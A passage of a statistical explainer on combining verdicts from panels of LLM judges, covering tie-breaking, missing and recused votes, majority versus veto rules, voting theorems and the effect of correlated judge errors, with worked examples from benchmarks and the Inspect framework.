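The last step turns the probabilities into a verdict. With a win coded as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the error is the distance from the true label, so naming the wrong winner costs twice as much as missing a tie. The expected cost of calling a win is P(tie) + 2P(loss), and the expected cost of calling a tie is P(win) + P(loss). Calling a win is therefore cheaper only if

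P(win) > P(tie) + P(loss).

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the verdict is a win if P(win) is more than one half, a loss if P(loss) is more than one half, and a tie otherwise. With probabilities of 45% for a win, 15% for a tie and 40% for a loss, the verdict is a tie even though that is the least likely label. This is sensible if naming the wrong winner is twice as bad as missing a tie. If every error matters equally, the evaluator should choose the most probable label.

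With the average parameters that the researchers fitted for Chinese–English translation (β = 0.87, e^η₀ = 0.47 and γ = 0.56), the two counts give:

| Wins–ties–losses | s | t | P(win) | P(tie) | P(loss) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–3–4 | 0.09 | −1.18 | 48% | 11% | 41% | Tie |
| 9–3–0 | 1.15 | −1.18 | 82% | 7% | 11% | Win |

The verdict also depends on where the parameters come from. With the average parameters for a set of mathematics questions, even 9–3–0 is a tie, with only a 10% chance of a win. Half the pairs in that set are ties by construction, because both answers are correct or both are incorrect. A judge may have a good reason to prefer one of two incorrect answers, but the benchmark still counts that preference as an error.

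The method beat majority voting on all eight tasks. These are four of the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with twelve votes per pair, half in each order:

| Task | Pairs labelled as ties | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, fitted model | Mean error, majority vote | Mean error, fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 18.3% | 53.9% | 60.7% | 0.527 | 0.497 |
| English–German translation | 23.7% | 46.7% | 51.6% | 0.648 | 0.588 |
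| Factuality | 53.3% | 42.4% | 56.6% | 0.647 | 0.451 |
| Mathematics | 49.8% | 63.5% | 72.3% | 0.384 | 0.285 |

The researchers also compared the fitted model with eight individual human raters on Chinese–English translation, testing each against the consensus of the others. The model did better than seven of the eight.

Part of the fitted model's gain over majority voting comes from learning how common ties are in the labels. On factuality, 53.3% of pairs were labeled as ties, but majority voting produced ties on only about 6%. Calling every factuality pair a tie would give 53.3% accuracy and a mean error of 0.467, far better than majority voting and close to the fitted model. On mathematics, the fitted model clearly beats always calling a tie.

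The comparison also gives the fitted model an advantage, because it learns from labels for 5% of the pairs and majority voting uses none. Twenty labelled pairs were enough to beat majority voting, though, on the two tasks for which the paper reports this comparison, and the benefit levelled off by about 100 pairs. But parameters fitted on translation usually worked poorly on the other tasks, as did parameters from those tasks when applied to translation. The votes also came from repeated runs of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a panel of different judges.

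### What draws mean in arena rankings

Rankings built from many pairwise votes usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a draw is worth half a point, and a model rated 1,200 should average about 0.76 points per comparison against one rated 1,000. If they draw, the higher-rated model has scored less than expected, so its rating falls and the other model's rises.

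Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested the effect of ignoring draws when updating model ratings. They used about 160,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Draws made up 30% to 40% of the votes. When the researchers stopped updating ratings after draws, the ratings predicted later votes, including draws, slightly better. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% across four rating systems. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference.

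Draws depended more on the question than on the gap between the two models' ratings, which hardly mattered except for the pairs furthest apart. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) add in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that similar answers produce ties. In 1.8 million Arena votes, people called a tie on 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model and on 35% of those between unrelated models. Pairs with more similar wording also tied more often. When people did choose between related models, though, their votes were more lopsided than the models' overall scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that named a winner, compared with the 60.3% implied by the two models' results against other models.

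How the evaluator handles ties affects the size of this effect. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much to multiply the log-odds of a win between two versions of the same model. The multiplier is 1.37 if they drop ties, 1.21 if they give ties their own probability in a Davidson model, and 1.19 if they count each tie as half a win. For a version that the ordinary scores expect to win 70% of the time, that means 76% with ties dropped and 73% with half wins. (The choice between half wins and explicit tie models is an old one, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compared 30 variants on Arena data.)

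These are human votes, but a ranking based on model judges makes the same assumption if it counts ties as half wins. A team testing a new version against the old one should therefore report wins, ties and losses separately. Otherwise, 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses get the same score as 60 wins and 40 losses, even though the new version lost half as often in the first case.

### How often a panel deadlocks

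Suppose an even number of judges, 2m, choose between two options. If each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance of an even split is

C(2m, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^m,

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose which half of the judges are right. For judges who are right 80% of the time, this gives 32% for two judges, 15.4% for four and 8.2% for six.

If three equally accurate judges choose among three labels, and their errors fall equally on the two wrong ones, all three give different answers on 4.8% of items.

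Losing a judge is often the bigger problem. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time reach the correct majority on 89.6% of items. If one drops out, the other two are both right on 64% of items, both wrong on 4% and split on 32%. Settling each split with a coin toss gives 80% accuracy, the same as a single judge.

Microsoft's *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, whose panel checks individual claims in answers about office documents, shows how often this would happen with real judges:

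| Judge removed | Judges left | Share of claims on which they split |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.0% |

All three rates are well below 32%. This may be because the judges are right more than 80% of the time, but two judges who make the same mistake also agree, so a low deadlock rate doesn't show that a panel is accurate. If the judges' errors have correlation φ, the chance of a split falls to 2p(1 − p)(1 − φ). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured an average correlation of 0.33 on a task with two options, which would reduce 32% to about 21%.

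The splits in Microsoft's panel also followed a pattern. Claude passed 63.5% of claims, GPT 53.6% and Gemini 41.7%. The gap between Claude and Gemini is 21.8 percentage points, and they disagreed on 22.0% of claims, so in nearly every disagreement Claude must have passed the claim and Gemini failed it. If GPT dropped out, the rule for breaking deadlocks would decide whether the strict or the lenient judge prevailed:

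| Panel and rule | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| All three judges, majority vote | 54.0% |
| Claude and Gemini, deadlock counts as pass | 63.6% |
| Claude and Gemini, deadlock counts as half | 52.6% |
| Claude and Gemini, deadlock counts as fail | 41.6% |

The benchmark passes a claim only if it gets at least two votes. If that threshold were kept with only two judges, both would have to pass the claim, as in the last row, and the pass rate would fall by more than 12 points. If GPT's verdicts were missing on only a random 5% of claims, the pass rate would fall by about 0.6 points.

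### Breaking a deadlock

Unless the evaluator calls in another judge, a rule has to settle the item with the votes available.

| Rule | Same result on a rerun with the same votes? | Which side it favours | Needs labelled data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option in a list | Only if the order is fixed | Whichever option comes first | No |
| Seeded random choice | Yes, if the seed and item order are fixed | Neither, on average | No |
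| Most accurate judge | Yes, if the accuracy ranking is fixed | That judge's preferences | Yes |
| Default verdict | Yes | The default | No |
| Half credit | Yes | Neither, but it pulls the pass rate towards 50% | No |

Breaking ties by list order is the hardest method to defend, and evaluators can adopt it without noticing. ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item, broke ties by the order in which a Python counter had stored the labels, and its documentation didn't mention this. This affected 28 of the 3,000 items that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* drew from the dataset. Switching all 28 to the other label changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. In a live panel, a counter that stores votes as they arrive could let the fastest judge decide a tie.

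A seeded random choice favours neither side, but if all the choices come from a single sequence of random numbers, adding or removing an item may change how later deadlocks are resolved. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* avoids this by computing each choice from a hash, a fixed scrambling of the item's number and its votes. Random choices still add noise, moving the pass rate by about 2.2 points in a typical run with 20 deadlocks among 100 items.

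Letting the most accurate judge break ties is reasonable in a large panel, and Scarinci and colleagues do this for the rare ties among their 21 judges. In a panel of two judges choosing between two options, this rule makes the less accurate judge pointless, because the panel's verdict always matches the other judge's. The rule can also introduce favouritism when the tie-breaking judge comes from the same family as a model being judged. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did.

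**A default verdict** suits decisions in which one kind of error is clearly worse than the other. If a deadlock counts as a fail, two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time pass 4% of bad answers and fail 36% of good ones. That may be acceptable for a safety check, but it would distort a benchmark score.

**Half credit** scores a deadlock as half a point. On average this gives the same result as breaking deadlocks with a fair random choice, but it adds no noise, so it is the best of these rules for a benchmark that reports only a pass rate. It can't be used to decide whether a particular answer passes. In a pairwise comparison, a deadlock also gets the same half point as a declared tie, so the evaluator should report the number of each separately.

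## Split votes and the rules for counting them

The counting rule determines which side wins a split vote, and it can also change the result when a vote is missing. For example, a rule can count two passes and a missing vote as either two out of two or two out of three.

### The rules in symbols

Suppose a panel has n judges, or seats. P of them vote pass, F vote fail and M abstain or are missing, so P + F + M = n.

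| Rule | The answer passes if | What a missing vote does |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | P > F | Adds nothing to either side |
| Majority of votes cast | P > (P + F)/2 | Lowers the number of passes needed |
| Majority of all seats | P > n/2 | Leaves the number needed unchanged |
| Supermajority of votes cast | P ≥ q(P + F), with q above one half | Lowers the number of passes needed |
| Supermajority of all seats | P ≥ qn, with q above one half | Leaves the number needed unchanged |
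| Unanimity of all seats | P = n | Prevents a pass |
| Veto by v judges | F < v | Counts as no objection |

With two labels, plurality and majority of votes cast give the same result, but with three they can differ. In a 4–3–2 vote, the label with four votes has a plurality but not a majority.

The word "majority" doesn't fully specify a rule. As Vermeule (2005) explains in *Absolute Voting Rules*, a complete voting rule needs a multiplier, such as one half or two thirds, and a multiplicand, which may be the votes cast or all the members. If five judges return PPF--, a pass has two of the three votes cast, which political scientists call a simple majority, but it lacks an absolute majority, which would take three of the five judges. Dougherty and Edward (2010), in *The Properties of Simple Vs. Absolute Majority Rule*, note that this difference had received little attention, although it can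 change the result when voters abstain or are absent.

A quorum can be added to any of these rules. The panel then gives no verdict unless at least k judges vote (P + F ≥ k). This prevents one judge from deciding for the whole panel when the others cast no vote, but it also means that a vote against an answer can help it pass. Suppose a panel of three needs all three votes. PP- then has no verdict, but if the third judge votes fail, the panel reaches its quorum and the answer passes two to one.

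The evaluator also has to decide whether an abstention counts towards the quorum. Counting it is reasonable because an abstaining judge has read the answer, unlike a judge whose request timed out.

### May's theorem and the safety gate

The best-known argument for majority voting is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). It concerns a group choosing between two options. In the notation of Hansen's *Kenneth O. May* (2009), each vote Dᵢ is 1 for the first option, −1 for the second or 0 for indifference. A rule f turns the votes into a result, which is also 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means a tie.

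The theorem is that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. For each condition, Hansen gives a rule that breaks it but meets the other three.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every set of votes has exactly one result, which may be a tie | Both options win when the votes are level |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which judge cast which vote | One judge's vote counts twice |
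| Neutrality | Reversing every vote reverses the result | A pass needs more than twice as many votes as a fail |
| Positive responsiveness | If the result is a tie or a pass and one judge moves towards pass, the result is a pass | Only a unanimous vote produces a winner |

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes of each kind matters. If the votes are level and the rule gives a pass, neutrality requires a fail when every judge reverses its vote. But the numbers are unchanged, so the result must still be a pass, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a fail, so level votes must give a tie. If passes lead by one, changing one pass to an abstention makes the votes level and gives a tie. By positive responsiveness, changing it back must then give a pass. Repeating this step covers larger leads, and by neutrality the result is a fail when fails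 lead.

A safety gate that blocks an answer on a single fail is not neutral. It blocks an answer with votes PPF, so neutrality would require it to pass one with votes PFF, but it blocks that too. It meets the other three conditions. The people who use the gate think releasing a bad answer is worse than blocking a good one, so its lack of neutrality isn't a defect. But without a quorum, the gate also passes an answer on which no judge voted, because there are no fail votes.

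Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that a rule with both anonymity and neutrality must produce a tie when the votes are level. Breaking the tie therefore means giving up one of them, as a default verdict does with neutrality and a casting vote for the most accurate judge does with anonymity. Miller also shows that a majority of all seats meets May's conditions only when nobody abstains. If the rule declares a tie whenever neither side has enough votes, one more vote may not break it, and if the rule keeps the status quo instead, it favours one side.

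May's conditions require fairness between voters and between options, but they don't require the group to be right. A judge model has no claim to equal influence, as a citizen may have, so an evaluator who knows that one judge is more accurate has good reason to give its vote more weight. The theorem also treats a vote of 0 as indifference, which may suit a judge that finds the arguments evenly balanced but not one that timed out before giving an opinion.

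The theorem also covers only two options. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that with more than two options, many rules satisfy the conditions, including plurality and adding up ranks. The theorem therefore doesn't single out a rule for panels that choose among labels such as "correct", "partly correct" and "incorrect".

### One hundred items under seven rules

Suppose three judges grade 100 answers, and 16 of the items are missing one vote:

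| Votes | Items |
|---|---|
| PPP | 50 |
| PPF | 14 |
| PFF | 8 |
| FFF | 12 |
| PP- | 6 |
| PF- | 7 |
| FF- | 3 |

The team will release the model if at least 75% of its answers pass.

| Rule | Passes | Items counted | Pass rate | Clears 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of seats, deadlocks pass | 77 | 100 | 77.0% | Yes |
| Majority, complete ballots only | 64 | 84 | 76.2% | Yes |
| Majority of seats, deadlocks unscored | 70 | 93 | 75.3% | Yes |
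| Majority of seats, deadlocks get half a point | 73.5 | 100 | 73.5% | No |
| Majority of seats, deadlocks fail | 70 | 100 | 70.0% | No |
| One fail vetoes | 56 | 100 | 56.0% | No |
| Three passes required | 50 | 100 | 50.0% | No |

The first five rules all use a majority and differ only in how they handle incomplete or deadlocked votes. Two of the three rules that meet the threshold do so by dropping items.

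A third vote could change the majority verdict only on the seven PF- items, so a full panel would have passed between 70% and 77% of items. The model needs five of those seven to reach the bar. We can roughly estimate how many it would get from the complete ballots. If we hide one vote at random on each, every one of the 14 PPF and eight PFF items is equally likely to become PF-, and the hidden vote is a pass for the PPF items and a fail for the PFF items. That suggests the model would pass 14 out of 22 deadlocks, or 64%, which would add about 4.5 passes and bring the total to 74.5%.

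This estimate is just below the bar, while both rules that drop items give estimates just above it, because the missing votes fell mostly on contested items. Hiding one vote at random from each complete ballot would turn 17.5% of them into PF-, but 44% of the incomplete ballots are PF-. Dropping those items removes answers with a below-average chance of passing.

A difference this small means little, because with 100 questions, chance in their selection alone typically moves a pass rate near 75% by about four points. The pass rates under the veto and the three-pass rule are about 20 points lower, which is too large a gap to dismiss the same way, and these rules also measure something different. A majority rule estimates how many answers most judges would accept, while a veto estimates how many would draw no objection.

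### When a veto equals a supermajority

The last two rules in the table differ only when a judge gives neither a pass nor a fail. The veto blocks an answer with even one fail, while the other rule requires three passes. The veto passes 56 items and the other rule passes 50, because only the veto passes the six PP- items, which have two passes and no fail.

In general, an answer survives a veto by v judges if it has at most v − 1 fails. Since F = n − P − M, that means

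P ≥ n − v + 1 − M.

On a full panel, M is zero and the veto is the same as requiring n − v + 1 passes. Each missing vote lowers the veto's requirement by one, while a supermajority of all seats keeps its original requirement. A missing vote therefore has the effect of a pass under the veto and a fail under the supermajority. The rule in *Cherry-pick Override* that lets one "conflicting" vote block the panel is also a veto, so it can't block the panel if that vote is missing.

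### Fourteen judges and a four-vote veto

Jain and colleagues provide the best test of these rules on judges that often return no usable vote. The same 14 models wrote feedback on student programs and judged it, and the goal was to estimate each model's precision, the share of its feedback that is valid. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models, whose precision ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%. A method's error is the largest gap, across those six models, between its estimate of a model's precision and the precision calculated from the human labels.

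The judges accepted far too much invalid feedback. Most recognised more than 96% of valid feedback (their true positive rate), but most also rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback (their true negative rate). Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but had the lowest true positive rate (83.8%). Even after the repairs, every judge missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback, and no voting rule can recover an error that no judge reported.

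The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points for one model. The panel did better, but the outcome depended heavily on how it treated missing labels, which made up 9.7% of the total before repair and 3.5% afterwards:

| Rule | Largest error before repair | Largest error after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: valid if at least 8 of 14 judges say so | 14.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Veto: invalid if at least 4 judges say so | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |

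The majority rule's error of 14.8 points must have come from underestimating a model's precision. Agreeable judges can't explain it, because even a panel that approved everything would have overestimated the least precise model by only 13.5 points. The rule underestimated precision because it counted feedback with fewer than eight "valid" votes as invalid, even when the shortfall was due to missing votes. If each label had gone missing independently, hardly any good feedback would have lost enough votes to be rejected, so the missing labels were probably concentrated on particular pieces of feedback.

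Missing labels affected the veto less because they can't trigger it. Jain and colleagues describe it as largely unaffected. The 4.4-point figure, which an appendix reports for a test on models held out from calibration, suggests some effect, but a much smaller one than for the majority rule.

The researchers also compared the veto with a supermajority of 10 out of 14, and call the two conceptually equivalent. But a four-vote veto corresponds exactly to a supermajority of 11, since 14 − 4 + 1 = 11, and a supermajority of 10 corresponds to a five-vote veto. With ten "valid" and four "invalid" votes, the supermajority accepts the feedback and the veto rejects it. With nine "valid" votes and five missing, the veto accepts the feedback and the supermajority rejects it. The comparison therefore changes both the threshold and the treatment of missing votes. Their graphs of every threshold are more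 informative, and the curves for the two kinds of rule mirror each other once the labels have been repaired.

An evaluator can't simply copy the threshold of four, because Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find it, as they acknowledge. The 2.8 points also appear to come from the same six models, which would make the result somewhat optimistic.

#### Good totals from poor verdicts

A panel can estimate a model's precision closely even if it judges individual answers poorly. The four-vote veto accepted 95.5% of valid feedback but rejected only 30.9% of invalid feedback, and majority voting rejected even less of the invalid feedback (19.2%). If a model wrote 1,000 pieces of feedback and 925 were valid, about the average in the study, the veto would wrongly reject about 42 valid pieces and accept about 52 invalid ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated precision would be 93.5%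 instead of the true 92.5%.

That is good enough for comparing models but useless for filtering out invalid feedback, because more than two thirds of it gets through. The veto would also overestimate a much weaker model. If only half of the feedback were valid and the veto's two rates stayed the same, it would accept 82%. The threshold of four suits models whose feedback is valid about nine times out of ten.

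#### Correcting the total instead of the votes

For better estimates, Jain and colleagues stopped counting votes and modelled the judges' errors. Let gᵢ be the precision of model i, and let vⱼ⁺ and vⱼ⁻ be the true positive and true negative rates of judge j. The judge should then label this share of the model's feedback valid:

Pᵢⱼ = gᵢvⱼ⁺ + (1 − gᵢ)(1 − vⱼ⁻).

The share of feedback a judge approves is the valid feedback it accepts plus the invalid feedback it fails to catch. For a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback, this share is 0.75 + 0.21g, where g is the model's precision. A model with 85% precision gets 92.9% approval and one with 95% precision gets 95.0%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to about two. An evaluator can reverse the calculation to estimate precision, but with only one such judge, a one-point error in the approval rate moves the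 estimate by almost five points.

Using all the judges together makes the estimate more stable. The researchers fitted 42 unknowns (14 precisions, plus two rates for each of the 14 judges) to 196 approval rates. They penalised fits that differed from the human labels, with the heaviest penalty on errors in the true negative rates.

Without human labels, the method was off by as much as 15.8 points, worse than the voting rules. With labels for one model, it matched the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points. Missing labels made almost no difference.

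The paper calls this twice as good as the veto, but the two errors are calculated differently. Calibration used five of the six labelled models, which left one for each test, so the 1.2 points are an average of six single errors. The veto's 2.8 points are the largest of six errors. The advantage still looks real, because with four or more labelled models even the least favourable choice of calibration models beat the best voting rule.

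The method assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades, which may not hold if a new model makes subtler mistakes. It also needs a lot of labelling, about 200 hours for five of the six models. It estimates a model's overall precision but doesn't give a verdict on individual items, so a team that has to accept or reject a particular answer still needs a counting rule.

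### How Inspect changed its panel rule

According to UK AISI's *Changelog*, Inspect began requiring votes from more than half of the whole panel in version 0.3.262, released on 2 September 2026. Before that, the most common grade won, and Inspect broke ties using the order in which the evaluator had listed the judges.

Under the old rule, each PF- item in the example above was scored by the vote of whichever of the two voting judges came first in the list. The pass rate could range from 70%, if the judge that voted fail always came first, to 77%, if the judge that voted pass always did. The new rule leaves those items unscored and reports 75.3%. A software update that changes the rule could therefore change whether a model meets the team's bar, even if every vote stays the same.

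The two rules differ even more when judges can award partial credit. If three judges answer "correct", "partly correct" and "incorrect", the old rule returns the first judge's grade and the new one gives no verdict. If two of five judges answer "correct", one "partly correct" and one "incorrect", and the fifth reply is unreadable, the old rule returns "correct" with two votes, but the new rule gives no verdict because it requires three.

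The new rule is better because the order of a list has nothing to do with the quality of an answer. Its weakness is that it excludes contested items from the accuracy figure, but Inspect stores each judge's vote with the result, so an evaluator can recover and report them.

The names of these rules are easy to confuse. In UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, "mode" means the most common score, and "majority" means a score held by more than half, with no score returned if there isn't one. In older UK AISI documentation, a function called "majority_vote" returned the most frequent score, which is a plurality. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* still uses "mode" in an example of roughly how the built-in panels work, so anyone who copies the example gets a plurality count. It also describes an option called "collect", which keeps all the votes as a list so that the evaluator can compare several rules afterwards.

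Inspect also has an "at_least_k" rule, which gives 1 if at least k grades are correct and 0 otherwise. With three judges and k = 3, it would pass 50 of the 100 items, because a missing vote counts against the answer.

Microsoft's panel grader drops missing votes. Its "min" option takes the lowest remaining score, so a single fail vote fails the item, and 56 of the 100 items pass. Its "majority" option uses the mean when an item has one pass, one fail and one missing vote (PF-). With plain pass/fail votes that mean is 0.5, which equals the default pass mark, so the item passes and the 100 items would score 77%. With a finer scale, the mean could fall on either side of the pass mark. If every judge fails to respond, the grader fails the answer, so a complete outage looks like a bad result for the model under test.

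### When a judge steps aside

Sometimes a vote is missing by design. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on legal consultations in which the model had to question a simulated client and then write a memo. The judges were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each was excluded from scoring models made by its own company. The final score was the median when all three judges scored a model, and the mean when an exclusion left only two.

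The researchers chose the median because it works like a majority vote for scores. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score that no judge gave. Two judges who disagree have no majority, so the researchers averaged their scores.

The choice between median and mean affects scores on this benchmark. The researchers compared the two on 168,383 sets of three scores. For the measure of whether a memo addressed the right legal issues, they differed by an average of 0.066 on a 0-to-1 scale, and by more than 0.05 in over half the cases. For Resolution, the headline measure of legal reasoning, the average difference was 0.038.

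These differences are on individual consultations and may partly cancel in a model's overall score. But recusal affects only some models. Eight of the 26 models, including six of the top seven, were made by the same company as one of the judges, so their scores are means from two judges. The other 18 models have medians from three. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.440 on Resolution, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview 0.435 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.433. These gaps are small enough that the difference in rules could have decided the order.

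Which judge abstains also matters. Suppose three judges would score a memo 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, for a median of 0.4. If the harshest judge abstains, the mean of the other two scores is 0.6. If the most generous judge abstains, it is 0.35.

Recusal is still sensible, since judges may favour models from their own company. For a close comparison, the evaluator can score both models with the same judges and the same rule. To compare Claude Opus 4.7 with Qwen, for example, the evaluator would average the GPT and Gemini scores for both. Zhang and colleagues keep each judge's scores, so this requires no new judgments.

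### Weighing votes instead of counting them

A count gives every vote the same weight, but a fail from a judge that approves nearly everything is stronger evidence than a pass from the same judge. If judges err independently, probability theory gives the weight each vote should have.

Jain and colleagues' two error rates are enough to calculate the weights when no votes are missing. Let t be the chance that a judge passes a good answer and r the chance that it fails a bad one, counting only the items on which it votes. To include missing votes, let a be the chance that its vote goes missing on a good answer and b the chance that it goes missing on a bad one. For each possible event, divide its probability for a good answer by its probability for a bad one. Independence allows the evaluator to multiply these ratios across judges, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

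log-odds that the answer is good = ln[Pr(good)/Pr(bad)] + the sum of the weights.

The weights are:

pass: ln[t(1 − a) / ((1 − r)(1 − b))]

fail: ln[(1 − t)(1 − a) / (r(1 − b))]

missing: ln(a/b).

If votes go missing equally often on good and bad answers, a equals b and a missing vote has a weight of ln 1, which is zero. The evaluator can then ignore it and use the remaining votes. If a and b differ, a missing vote is evidence about whether the answer is good.

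Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on both good and bad answers. In the last column below, the judge's verdict is missing for 2% of good answers and 15% of bad ones, as in the earlier example of exclusion.

| Vote | Weight if gaps are uninformative | Weight if a = 0.02 and b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | +1.39 | +1.53 |
| Fail | −1.39 | −1.24 |
| Missing | 0 | −2.01 |

In the second case, a missing verdict is stronger evidence against the answer than a fail. That could happen if the judge often refuses to grade dangerous answers. If good and bad answers are equally common and all three judges behave this way, an item with one pass, one fail and one missing verdict (PF-) has a 15% chance of being good, so it makes sense to fail it. If missing verdicts are uninformative, the chance is 50%.

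Timeouts and refusals therefore need separate weights. Estimating these weights takes human labels, and many of them when the events are rare. If a judge refuses to grade 15% of bad answers, a sample of 30 bad answers will contain only four or five refusals on average.

The weights also help to explain why a veto suited Jain and colleagues' judges. With t = 0.96 and r = 0.25, a pass has a weight of +0.25 and a fail has a weight of −1.83, so one fail cancels about seven passes. If 92.5% of feedback is valid and 14 such judges vote independently, three "invalid" votes are enough to make the feedback more likely invalid than valid. The threshold remains three even if seven of the 14 votes go missing at random, because each pass carries little information. The researchers used their threshold of four for a different purpose, to estimate precision, and their judges were not independent, but in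 this calculation too, a small minority of fails can outweigh a large majority of passes.

#### Choosing the rule from the cost of errors

The log-odds also show when a gate should use a majority, a veto or a requirement of three passes. Passing an answer makes sense if the odds that it is good are greater than the harm of passing a bad answer divided by the harm of failing a good one. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, good and bad answers are equally common, and missing votes carry no information, each pass multiplies the odds by four and each fail divides them by four. Three passes then give odds of 64 to 1, two passes and a missing vote give 16 to 1, two passes and a fail give 4 to 1, and a pass, a fail and a missing vote give even odds.

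| Harm of a wrong pass, compared with a wrong fail | Votes that should pass | Matching rule | Pass rate in the 100-item example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between a quarter as bad and equally bad | PPP, PP-, PPF, PF- | Majority, deadlocks pass | 77% |
| 1 to 4 times as bad | PPP, PP-, PPF | Majority, deadlocks fail | 70% |
| 4 to 16 times as bad | PPP, PP- | One fail vetoes | 56% |
| 16 to 64 times as bad | PPP | Three passes required | 50% |

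The veto in the third row needs a quorum of two. A single pass vote with two votes missing gives odds of 4 to 1 that the pass is correct, which is too low when a wrong pass is more than four times as bad as a wrong fail.

A team can therefore derive the rule from how much worse one error is than the other. The exact boundaries also depend on the judges' accuracy, how common bad answers are, and whether the judges' errors are independent. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, three passes are weaker evidence than 64 to 1, and a gate that relies on them will let through more bad answers than the team expects.

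## What agreement and disagreement among judges show

Real judges don't err independently, though the usual argument for panels and the odds at the end of the last section both assume they do. Some of their splits also have causes that another vote won't fix.

### The jury theorem

The argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. It assumes that one option is correct, that each voter has the same probability of picking it, which is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake on an item doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority vote among five people is more accurate than one among three, and accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

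If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6% of items, as quoted earlier. This rises to 94.2% with five judges and 98.0% with nine.

The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority less accurate on items that mislead most of them. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

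Even a few shared mistakes make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose all the judges get the same 10% of items wrong, and each is independently right on 88.9% of the rest. Each judge is still 80% accurate overall, but the majority of three is right 86.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% if all their mistakes were independent. Adding judges cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

### Nine judges, about two votes

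*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple, measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 items sampled from each of three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI items, the models stated whether the first of two sentences implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For AlphaNLI items, they picked the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

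For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors across the items. The average of these correlations, r, goes into a formula from survey research, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine judges count as nine votes if r is 0 and as one vote if r is 1. On MNLI r was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The first five judges alone provide 1.96. As the number of judges grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so adding more such judges would never raise the total above about 2.6.

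Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is fixed in advance.

| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
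| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation. For the first three datasets, Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much the human labelers disagreed and measured each judge's error rate in each group. The simulation then drew each judge's vote independently using those error rates and took the majority. This accounts for some items being harder for everyone, to the extent that human disagreement reflects difficulty. On MNLI, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point shortfall.

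The 94% for MNLI is still not a realistic target. At least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 items, which means that many of the judges' "errors" were readings that a sizeable minority of people shared. But disputed labels can't be the main reason the panel had so few effective votes. It still had only 2.67 on those 179 clearer items, and RewardBench, which has fixed answers, gave the lowest figure of the four datasets.

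Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence than they would be if judges erred independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors were independent and their average accuracy were the same, unanimous verdicts would be rare but right more than 99% of the time. Unanimity is still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

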